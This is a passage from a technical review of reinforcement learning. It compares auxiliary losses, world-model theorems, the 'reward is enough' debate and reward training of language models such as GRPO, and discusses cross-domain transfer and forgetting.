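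Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that it took 89 and 66 directions to capture 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features on two groups of tasks, but only 21 and 15 without the encoder. They interpret this as a collapse that predictive learning prevents, but the lower counts may simply reflect the agent's input. The encoder-free agent's representation appears to be its raw input, which includes a text embedding that stays the same throughout each task. The two groups contain 12 and 6 tasks, so the embeddings can add at most 12 and 6 directions, however the agent trains. The critic's units are better evidence of a collapse, because they do learn, and far more of them became dormant in the encoder-free agent.

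MR.Q's features also transferred better than Newt's. After training on 200 tasks, both agents attempted 28 new ones. MR.Q's average normalised score started at 0.13 and Newt's at 0.09. After 200,000 more training steps on each task, MR.Q led 0.62 to 0.55 and was ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. On the original 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster, but the two agents ended with similar scores.

### Removing one signal at a time

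An agent that already uses two signals allows a different test, in which researchers block each signal in turn. The best-known example is Dreamer, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its encoder compresses each observation $x_t$ into features $z_t$, and a recurrent network with memory $h_t$ predicts the next features from past ones and the agent's actions. Part of the world model's loss is

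$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t),$$

where $c_t$ records whether the episode continues. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the observation, and the second rewards accurate prediction of the reward. The actor and critic then practise on sequences that the model generates.

On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping the features. The actor and critic still learned from reward in both cases. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, which is consistent with the claim that reward alone is a poor training signal for features.

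However, the ablation probably overstates the harm of training on reward alone. Dreamer also has a loss that makes its features more predictable, and constant features would minimize it. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by switching that loss off once it is low enough, but it is mainly reconstruction that forces the features to be informative. Without reconstruction, Dreamer may do worse than an agent designed from the start to learn from reward alone.

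Results were more mixed for the previous version of Dreamer, described in the 2020 paper *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. Blocking the reward gradients improved scores in 15 games, lowered them in 22 and made no difference in 18. The paper suggests that features that don't depend on past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which could explain the improvements. But reward gradients helped slightly more often than they hurt, even though reconstruction already supplied a rich signal.

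Dreamer also learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which requires a sequence of 12 items and gives only sparse rewards. Every Dreamer agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. Several strong competing methods got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. This shows that an agent with a world model can learn from rare rewards. It is weaker evidence about features, because Dreamer also practises inside its model and adjusts how much it explores based on the size of its returns.

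### Learning to reach goals without a reward

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents without reward in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Each agent is commanded to reach a particular position or arrangement. The critic computes one vector for the current state and action and another for a goal. A contrastive loss like ATC's trains it to place the two close together if the agent later reached that goal in the same episode, and farther apart if the goal comes from another episode. The actor then learns to choose actions whose vectors are close to the vector of the commanded goal. Even aimless episodes provide training data, because any state the agent reaches can serve as a goal.

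Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Deepening these agents' networks from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. In one humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Methods based on TD learning did no better or did worse with more than four layers.

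The deeper networks also had better features. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, a 4-layer critic's values seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the wall between them. A 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor, so it had learned something like path length without a reward.

Deeper agents also explore better, so Wang and colleagues separated the effect of exploration from the effect of better features. One agent collected experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Good features therefore helped independently of exploration, but only when the experience covered enough of the environment. In a separate test on a standard dataset of recorded experience, depth helped little.

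The comparison with TD learning doesn't show that reward was the obstacle to depth, because the contrastive critic differs from a TD critic not only in its training signal but also in learning by classification and not bootstrapping. Wang and colleagues found that extra layers helped even a simple method that imitates past actions leading to a goal, but that method also uses neither reward nor bootstrapping. The missing comparison is a network trained on reward without bootstrapping. The contrastive method suits tasks that consist of reaching a state, and it would need changes for a task like collecting green fruit while avoiding red.

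### Interference with the main task

An extra loss can damage the features that the agent needs for its main task. If $g_R$ is the gradient of the reward loss and $g_A$ that of the auxiliary loss, a small step of size $\eta$ along both changes the reward loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_R\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_R\cdot g_A\right).$$

When the gradients conflict, $g_R\cdot g_A$ is negative, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the reward loss rise. For example, if $g_R$ has length 0.1, $g_A$ has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, the reward loss rises when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. If $g_R$ is ten times smaller, the limit drops to 0.05. Agents that get little reward are therefore the easiest to disrupt, although they most need another signal.

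The weight on the auxiliary task needs tuning. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal found that too little or too much weight hurt performance, and that the best values ranged from 10 to 500 depending on the scenario and the prediction task. In their experiments, a poorly tuned weight still generally beat having no auxiliary task.

*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports a severe case in a robot policy that follows written instructions. The extra head predicted affordances, meaning how the robot could act on nearby objects. When the head's gradients entered the main network, the robot stopped following instructions. Blocking the gradients prevented this but also kept the extra task from directly improving the main network's features. The researchers instead passed the head's output to the policy through an added connection. If that connection started at zero, it never grew, because the policy could already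 do its task without it.

### Irrelevant detail

A reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for reward. Suppose an encoder can pass on only one number about each screen. It can record either the state of a flickering wall texture that covers 1,000 pixels or whether the goal is in view, which affects 4 pixels. Let each pixel that can't be reconstructed add 1 to the reconstruction loss, which has weight $\lambda$, and let leaving out the goal add 1 to the reward loss. The total loss is then $1+4\lambda$ if the encoder records the texture and $1000\lambda$ if it records the goal, so recording the texture gives the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.001.

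Jaderberg and colleagues tested image reconstruction as an extra task for A3C on three maze levels in Labyrinth, where the walls and floors shimmer. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no extra task. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction devoted too much of the network to irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely visible.

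Yet Dreamer depends on reconstruction more than on any other loss. Its networks are much larger than UNREAL's, which had two convolutional layers, so they may be able to represent both the texture and the goal. Hafner and colleagues also had to balance reconstruction against the loss that simplifies the features. Earlier world models had to simplify features strongly for 3D scenes full of unnecessary detail, but only weakly for games in which a single pixel may matter.

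A network can run out of capacity even with a better auxiliary task. When Stooke and colleagues trained one ATC encoder on all eight Atari games, performance on three games was worse than when they trained on each game separately. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered part of the lost performance. Even in a network with ample capacity, features with too much information can slow down policy learning, as Echchahed and Castro note.

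### Assumptions in the choice of task

Every auxiliary task is based on a guess about what will matter. For pixel control, the guess is that large visual changes are important, but these can include changes to a score counter. In one 3D scene that Stooke and colleagues examined, an encoder trained with pixel control focused on the score. ATC uses random shifts on the assumption that moving the whole picture by a few pixels makes no difference. In the Atari game Gravitar, the shifts hurt performance, and the researchers reduced the problem by shifting only one screen in ten. Prediction targets can also be useless, like the partly random symbols in Allchin's parity task.

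A designer who knows the task can choose much better targets, but they may contain the information that the reward failed to supply. For example, Nasir and colleagues had their gridworld agents predict text descriptions. The policy never receives these descriptions as input, but the training labels, which come from the simulator's rules, include the goal, the next subgoal and the agent's position. The agent is otherwise never given the goal or the rules.

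Agents with this extra head beat plain PPO on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks. Knowing the goal doesn't fully explain this, because in tests on two of these tasks, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while those that predicted only their position and recent progress did well. Agents succeeded on the easiest tasks with or without the extra head. They failed either way on the hardest 15, where the agent has to line up objects to create new ones before it can get any reward.

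## When is reward alone enough?

Programs that learned only from wins and losses play chess and Go better than any human. Some researchers conclude that reward is a sufficient training signal if the agent's world is rich enough.

### The argument from a rich world

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that has to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. It needs no separate objective for vision or memory, because it would go hungry without them. They suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter. In a world like ours, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects would collect more if it understood tides, used vehicles and persuaded people to help.

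On this view, features are narrow only when the training environment is. In the two-key example, the encoder could merge the red and blue keys because colour never affected the reward. Silver and colleagues think of generalisation as part of one long stream of experience, in which an animal keeps meeting new trees, injuries and droughts. Suppose the two-key world sometimes changes too, and in 1% of episodes a sign warns that blue keys cost a point. In those episodes, the best average return is 0.5 with separate features and 0 with merged ones. Merging the keys now costs

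$$0.01\times 0.5=0.005$$

per episode, so the reward does favour separating them. But that is only half a percent of the return, and an agent might train for a long time before such a small difference affected its features.

Silver and colleagues claim that reward is enough as the agent's goal. In reward-only training, reward is also the source of every gradient. Their hypothesis allows the agent to learn from other signals, for example by predicting its observations, so it is compatible with UNREAL and Dreamer. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. One can therefore accept their hypothesis and still believe that reward-only training gives poor features.

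The argument also applies only to agents that succeed. If maximising reward requires some ability, an agent that maximises reward must have it, but an agent that stops improving early, as A2C did on the parity task, may not. And an agent need not develop an ability that the training environment never requires. The CoinRun agents, for example, could earn full reward without recognising the coin.

### The replies

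An article in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it rests on repeated assertion. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, since one can describe almost any ability, after the fact, as useful for some reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation neither explains the observed facts about intelligence nor provides a good basis for building safe and robust agents.

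Other critics doubt that a single number can express every goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against reducing several objectives to one, while Silver and colleagues think a weighted sum can represent the trade-offs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards, which don't depend on the agent's history, can't express some tasks.

For example, suppose a designer wants a robot to turn the same way at two junctions, either left at both or right at both. If both options are optimal, then left and right must be equally good at each junction. Turning left at one and right at the other is then optimal too, which the designer wanted to rule out.

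These objections are mainly about whether reward can specify the right behaviour. A designer could write a perfect reward and still get poor features. For features, it is more relevant to ask what an agent has to know to succeed.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability.

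They prove that such an agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of how its environment works. If $P$ is the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives a method for extracting the estimate. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: the door opens at most $r$ times in 10 pushes, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. If the best choice changes from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ rises from 5 to 6, the door's probability of opening must be between about 0.55 and 0.65. Using more pushes narrows the range.

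For a transition with probability 0.5, the theorem limits the error in the agent's model to 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of depth 51. The same limit applies to an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate at depth 5,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 51, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 can be six times the probability itself, so even a perfect agent may know little about it.

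The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, its rules stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent observes the full state and has at least two actions;
- the agent's policy is deterministic and takes the goal as an input;
- the agent is competent at goals with more than one step.

The last assumption is essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals and reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to identify the action most likely to work. The other assumptions may be less important. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't observe everything, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

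Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small test environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The models extracted from these agents still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related theorem about changes to the environment instead of the goal. They show that an agent that can cope with a large enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

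### Recovering the rules from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove similar results for agents that learn values. The value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,M(s'),\qquad M(s')=r(s')+\gamma V(s').$$

Here $M(s')$ is the worth of arriving in state $s'$. Anyone who knows the agent's values, policy and reward function can calculate $Q$ and $M$, so the only unknowns are the transition probabilities $P$.

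Take a world with two rooms. Pushing the door in the left room takes the agent to the right room with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Reaching the right room earns 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Suppose the agent has learned that pushing the door is worth 0.75. Arriving in the right room is worth 1, and staying in the left room is worth $0.5\times 0.75=0.375$. Therefore

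$$0.75=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.375,\qquad p=\frac{0.75-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.6.$$

The agent's values contain the probability that the door opens, even though nobody trained it to predict this.

The calculation can be very sensitive to errors. If the agent underestimates the value of pushing the door by 0.01, the recovered probability falls only from 0.6 to 0.59. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the two rooms differ much less in value, and an error of the same size lowers it to 0.37.

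One reward was enough in this example because there was only one unknown. Now suppose an action can lead to an exit worth 1, a corridor worth 0.5 or a dead end worth 0. If the action is worth 0.5, it may always lead to the corridor, or it may lead to the exit half the time and the dead end the other half. A second reward of 1 for reaching the corridor would distinguish these cases, because under that reward the action would be worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

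Letcher and colleagues show that, in general, as many rewards as states are enough in finite environments with randomness, provided the rewards are sufficiently different from each other. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. The results assume that the agent observes the full state and has accurate values for all states and actions, including actions it never takes.

### When there is only one reward

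Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can pursue only one goal, because nobody can ask it to choose between other goals. But Letcher and colleagues show that in a finite, deterministic environment, the values for almost any single reward function determine all the environment's rules.

But "almost any" refers to reward functions that give each state its own arbitrary number, and designers seldom write such rewards. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, all positions at the same distance from it have the same value, so the values don't show which one a move leads to. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each state's reward. The two keys would then differ slightly in value, so an encoder could not merge them without some error. But if they differed by 0.01, the squared error from merging them would be only 0.000025 per key, and training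 might not correct it for a long time.

If chance plays a part in an environment, one reward may not be enough to work out its rules, even in principle. Letcher and colleagues describe environments with as few as four states in which nobody could work out the rules from any single reward function, even if they knew the values for every policy and every discount factor.

In practice, values learned from a few rewards can contain enough information to recover an accurate model of the environment. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then fitted a model of the arm's motion to the agents' values. The model was highly accurate, although the values had large errors. New policies trained entirely inside the model came close to the best possible performance on goals the agents had never pursued, including reaching particular speeds.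 Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car to four positions and a second to reach four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Both agents may have learned the same thing, as the researchers suggest, but the extraction method could also have biased both models in the same way.

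These methods work from an agent's outputs, so they don't show that its features contain a world model in a usable form. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test for features. They pass if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of the world from the network's activity, but no equally simple function can read it from the raw input. A table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem but fail this test. Networks can pass it in some cases; Li and colleagues cite evidence of map-like features in navigation agents with no explicit world model.

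### Chess and Go

Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They say it discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory without a separate objective for either.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the chess network's features to predict concepts that human players use, such as material advantage and king safety. The probes recovered many of these concepts, generally more accurately later in the network's training, although the network had never seen a human game.

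So a reward at the end of each game can lead to rich features. But AlphaZero had advantages that the maze agent lacks. Its designers gave it the rules of each game, so it could search through continuations before moving. The network then learned to predict the moves that the search selected, which gave it much more information about each position than the final result did. Self-play also kept the reward informative. When the players are equally strong and draws are rare, each wins about half the time, so the result carries close to 1 bit of information.

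KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned from self-play, still had serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit them. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played badly by normal standards. Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround some stones with a ring-shaped group, then capture the ring, which KataGo failed to recognize as in danger. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

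*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on positions of this kind, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. New attackers beat all three.

KataGo probably fails because strong players rarely create such rings, so self-play did little to train it on them. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board, so the weakness isn't specific to reward-only training. The extra signal did not prevent the failure, probably because it came from the same games.

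### Training on many tasks

Designers can add variety by generating many tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents in XLand, DeepMind's 3D simulation that generates landscapes, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a certain object, to bring two objects together or to stay out of another player's sight. The agents received a description of the goal and could make progress on many new tasks, including hide-and-seek, without further training.

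*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor that could improve at a new task over a few attempts. Its performance rose with larger networks, longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks. Choosing training tasks of suitable difficulty also helped.

These agents resemble those in the theorems because they take goals as inputs and must succeed at many of them. But their tasks still come from one generator, and the agents could lack knowledge that none of those tasks requires, just as they could if trained on a single reward.

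### Near-perfect policies for planning problems

The clearest success on unseen problems comes from classical planning, where a state is a list of facts such as "block A is on block B". Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained actor-critic agents on small problems and tested them on larger ones. Each move earned a reward of −1, and the policy chose among the possible next states.

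They used a graph neural network, which passes information between each object and the facts that mention it. The same weights work for any number of objects, so a network trained on seven blocks can also process a problem with twenty. The table shows results for a version that considers every possible next state during training. In tests, it always made the most probable move that didn't return to an earlier state.

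| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build one tower of blocks | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Build several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 26 of 26 |
| Carry balls between rooms | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Operate a lift | 2–8 floors | up to 59 floors | 30 of 30 |
| Deliver packages on a grid | smaller | larger | 24 of 24 |
| Visit cells on a grid | up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
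| Collect rewards among obstacles | grids 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
| Unlock doors and place keys | smaller | larger | 11 of 14 |
| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Move packages by truck and plane | smaller | larger | 8 of 22 |

Agents solved every test problem in six of the ten domains and 193 of the 220 problems overall. A more standard version, which learns from one sampled next state at a time, solved 192.

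Ståhlberg and colleagues also found why the other four domains were difficult. In the truck and plane domain, the network couldn't compute whether a vehicle carrying a package was in the right city, because that requires relating three objects at once. When the researchers added this fact to the input, the agents solved 91% of the problems. The remaining failures came from the penalty for each move, which pushed the agents to find the shortest plans. That is so hard in this domain that no compact policy can do it in general. When the researchers changed the objective to reaching the goal without going in circles, the agents solved every problem.

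So in this case the reward limited generalisation by asking for too much. Discounting has a similar drawback in mazes.

The agents failed to collect rewards when the nearest one was too far away. The network passed information only 30 times, so it couldn't measure longer distances. In the spanner domain, training included too few states from which the agent could no longer succeed. Replacing the critic with an exact table of values fixed this, and the agents solved all 22 problems. The researchers expect the changes that worked for trucks and planes to help with locked doors too, but have not managed to test this.

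These agents had a much easier task than an agent that learns from pixels. They were already given the objects, the relations between them, and the states they could reach next. Training also started from states chosen at random from all those reachable in a problem, so the agents didn't have to find the goal through random exploration.

### Rules inside a value function

Even an agent with a single reward function can learn some rules of its world. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. It also gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed.

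Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. To test whether the critic had learned this, the researchers edited game states to create four versions of each, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They excluded states where the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both items in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. In a similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

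Editing one item at a time gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the items affect the critic's output. It also rules out the simplest shortcut, valuing any state with a diamond. But all of these rules directly affect the reward, so the tests can't show whether the agent learned anything that its reward didn't require. They also don't show that the critic can predict the next state.

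The critic also used a shortcut, treating a full inventory as a sign that little reward was left, since the agent usually acquires items by completing achievements. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late states, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both kinds of state in 89.1% of pairs. If the agent were given tools without completing the achievements, the critic would probably underestimate how much reward the agent could still earn.

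The trained agent collected a diamond in only 35% of test episodes, and 69% of the episodes ended when it walked into lava. The reward explains this behaviour. An agent in full health that loses 0.1 now and regains it 50 steps later has a discounted return of

$$-0.1+0.1\times 0.99^{50}\approx -0.04,$$

while walking into lava costs nothing. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped doing this and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants. A failure that might have looked like poor features came from the design of the reward.

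### Which conditions matter?

These successes share several favourable conditions, but most of the experiments changed more than one of them at a time. The evidence is strongest for variety, because the CoinRun and Procgen experiments added levels while keeping the reward and network the same. But variety helps only with what varies, and the coin's position never varied in the original CoinRun levels.

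Experiments have also isolated the effects of the network and its input. Adding just one kind of fact to the input improved the truck and plane agents, and changing the activation function made features transfer better in the maze with 173 goals.

Frequent reward helped in controlled tests, such as Moalla and colleagues' experiment with hidden rewards in Phoenix and Allchin's with reward shaping. But Naderi and colleagues did not train a Crafter agent with rarer rewards, so it is unknown how much the game's 22 separate achievements mattered. In planning, the choice of starting states mattered. On a ball-carrying task, Ståhlberg and colleagues got the best results when they chose a new random state after every move, and worse results when they let the agent continue for several moves.

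The contribution of self-play is harder to judge. AlphaZero combined it with search and perfect knowledge of the rules, so its success doesn't show what self-play would achieve without them.

Most of these agents also had little need to learn to interpret images. AlphaZero received the positions of the pieces, the planning agents received lists of facts, the arm agents received angles and speeds, and the Crafter agent received symbols instead of pixels. The XLand agents, which learned from images, are the main exception, and they trained on an enormous number of tasks.

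## Do language models trained with reward have the same problem?

The language models behind today's chatbots learn most of their features before they receive any reward, so reward only has to adjust those features. Both drawbacks could still return, because reward is rare on hard problems and practice on one kind of problem may not help with others.

### Features first, reward second

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it, by minimising

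$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

During pretraining, every token is a training label, so the network gets a learning signal without first having to succeed at a task. The training text also covers chemistry, football and tax law, so the features have to be useful for far more purposes than they would under any single reward.

In the reward training that follows, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each new token is an action. If a program can check the final answer, for instance by running code against tests, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Open-ended conversation has no answer to check, so developers use a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses.

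The results of reward training depend heavily on pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same reward training to copies of OLMo models saved at different points in pretraining. Two copies each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems at the start, but in their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Both began with correct answers about equally rare, so the difference must have come from what the networks had already learned.

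Some copies even improved when a coin toss decided each reward. In one experiment, an earlier and a later copy trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. Single runs varied widely, and the best went from 13.5% to 80%. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the later copy must already have had much of the ability that training brought out.

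Prediction and reward can also complement each other. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied parity, the task on which Allchin's A2C agents learned nothing from reward. The models' training text contained many short solutions and a few long, step-by-step ones. With prediction alone, the models needed extreme amounts of data or computation to generalise. Adding reward training afterwards removed this need, because the models could already write an occasional long solution and reward made such solutions more common.

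### Eight attempts at one problem

A popular method for this training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works without a critic. The model writes a group of $N$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others. In the notation of Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon},$$

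where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a group of eight answers, this gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of a mixed group is

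$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% for $p=0.5$, 7.7% for $p=0.01$ and 0.8% for $p=0.001$. So even with good features, reward is still sparse on a problem that the model hardly ever solves. Good features do make this less damaging than in the maze, because the model can learn from easier problems in the meantime.

Reward training can also stall when a model always succeeds. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small models first learned to combine long sequences of permutations without error by training on worked solutions. When reward training began, every answer earned a reward of 1, so the gradient vanished and the models did not change. The researchers had to start again from less accurate models.

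A group that contains both right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee a useful signal. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a task in which the prompt lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains this point, and it may write down other points on the way. A model that keeps jumping between the chains is right about half the time, so nearly every group of eight would be mixed. But if all the starting points are far from the end, one good step hardly affects which end the model reaches, so the expected gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain, the same bottleneck as with parity.

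The model provably learns to follow the chain step by step if enough training examples start near the end. The proof assumes a simplified one-layer network with a slight initial bias toward moving forward, but experiments with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave similar results. The task was to solve systems of equations, ranked in difficulty by how much reasoning they required. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%, and with a mixture of only 1 to 10, it still solved 91.6%. The reward rule was the same in every case, so the difference came from the choice of training problems.

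### Do gains carry over to other domains?

Comparisons between domains usually change both the prompts and the source of the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, then tested every copy on mathematics, programming and conversation. The conversation score is the percentage of replies that another model preferred to a reference reply, adjusted for length.

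| Training prompts | Source of reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

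Maths and code improved by similar amounts almost regardless of how the model was trained. The maths prompts contained hardly any programming, yet training on them raised the code score by 24 points. Chat prompts worked nearly as well for maths as maths prompts did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Better formatting explains little of the gain in maths, because only 1.8% of answers were misformatted to begin with, while the share of MATH500 problems the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

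Narrowness appears in conversation. Models trained with an answer checker, which gives full marks to a correct answer even when the reply is unreadable, stayed far behind in conversation whatever prompts they were trained on. The reward model helped most when the prompts allowed replies to differ in more than the final answer.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a similar pattern across five domains: maths, coding, science, following instructions, and agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over several turns. The model was again Qwen3-4B-Base, but it had first had supervised training on 14 million examples. Reward training on maths raised its score on a set of difficult science questions from 42.7 to 58.5, while reward training on science raised it only to 53.8. But its tool-use score, which was 50.1 before reward training, stayed between 49.6 and 50.6 after training on any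 one of the other four domains. Training on tool use raised that score to 59.1, and training on all five domains together raised it to 60.7.

So the other domains helped with tool use only once the model had practised using tools. They also interfered very little. The model trained on all the domains scored at most 2.3 points below the relevant specialist on each of the nine tests, though it trained for more steps than any one specialist.

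These language models transferred much better than the ReLU networks did in the maze with 173 goals. However, the ReLU networks' encoders had learned everything from one reward, whereas the language models could draw on pretraining in every domain. The experiments therefore show that reward training on one task can improve behaviour on another, but not that features built by reward would transfer.

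### Forgetting

Training for a new task can also damage old abilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on identical data, either with reward or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised the MATH500 score from 40 to about 70. But supervised fine-tuning cut the model's score on a common-sense test from 77.6 to 30.1, while reward training left it at 76.1. Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast with chat data, where supervised training on 5,000 examples lowered the maths score from 71.6 to 46.2 and reward training on chat prompts raised it.

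The difference may depend less on reward than on who writes the answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies path-finding and proves that a basic policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 has the same loss as supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Those answers were already fairly likely, so learning from them changes the model less than copying someone else's solutions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task, and that learning from the model's own answers favours solutions close to the starting point.

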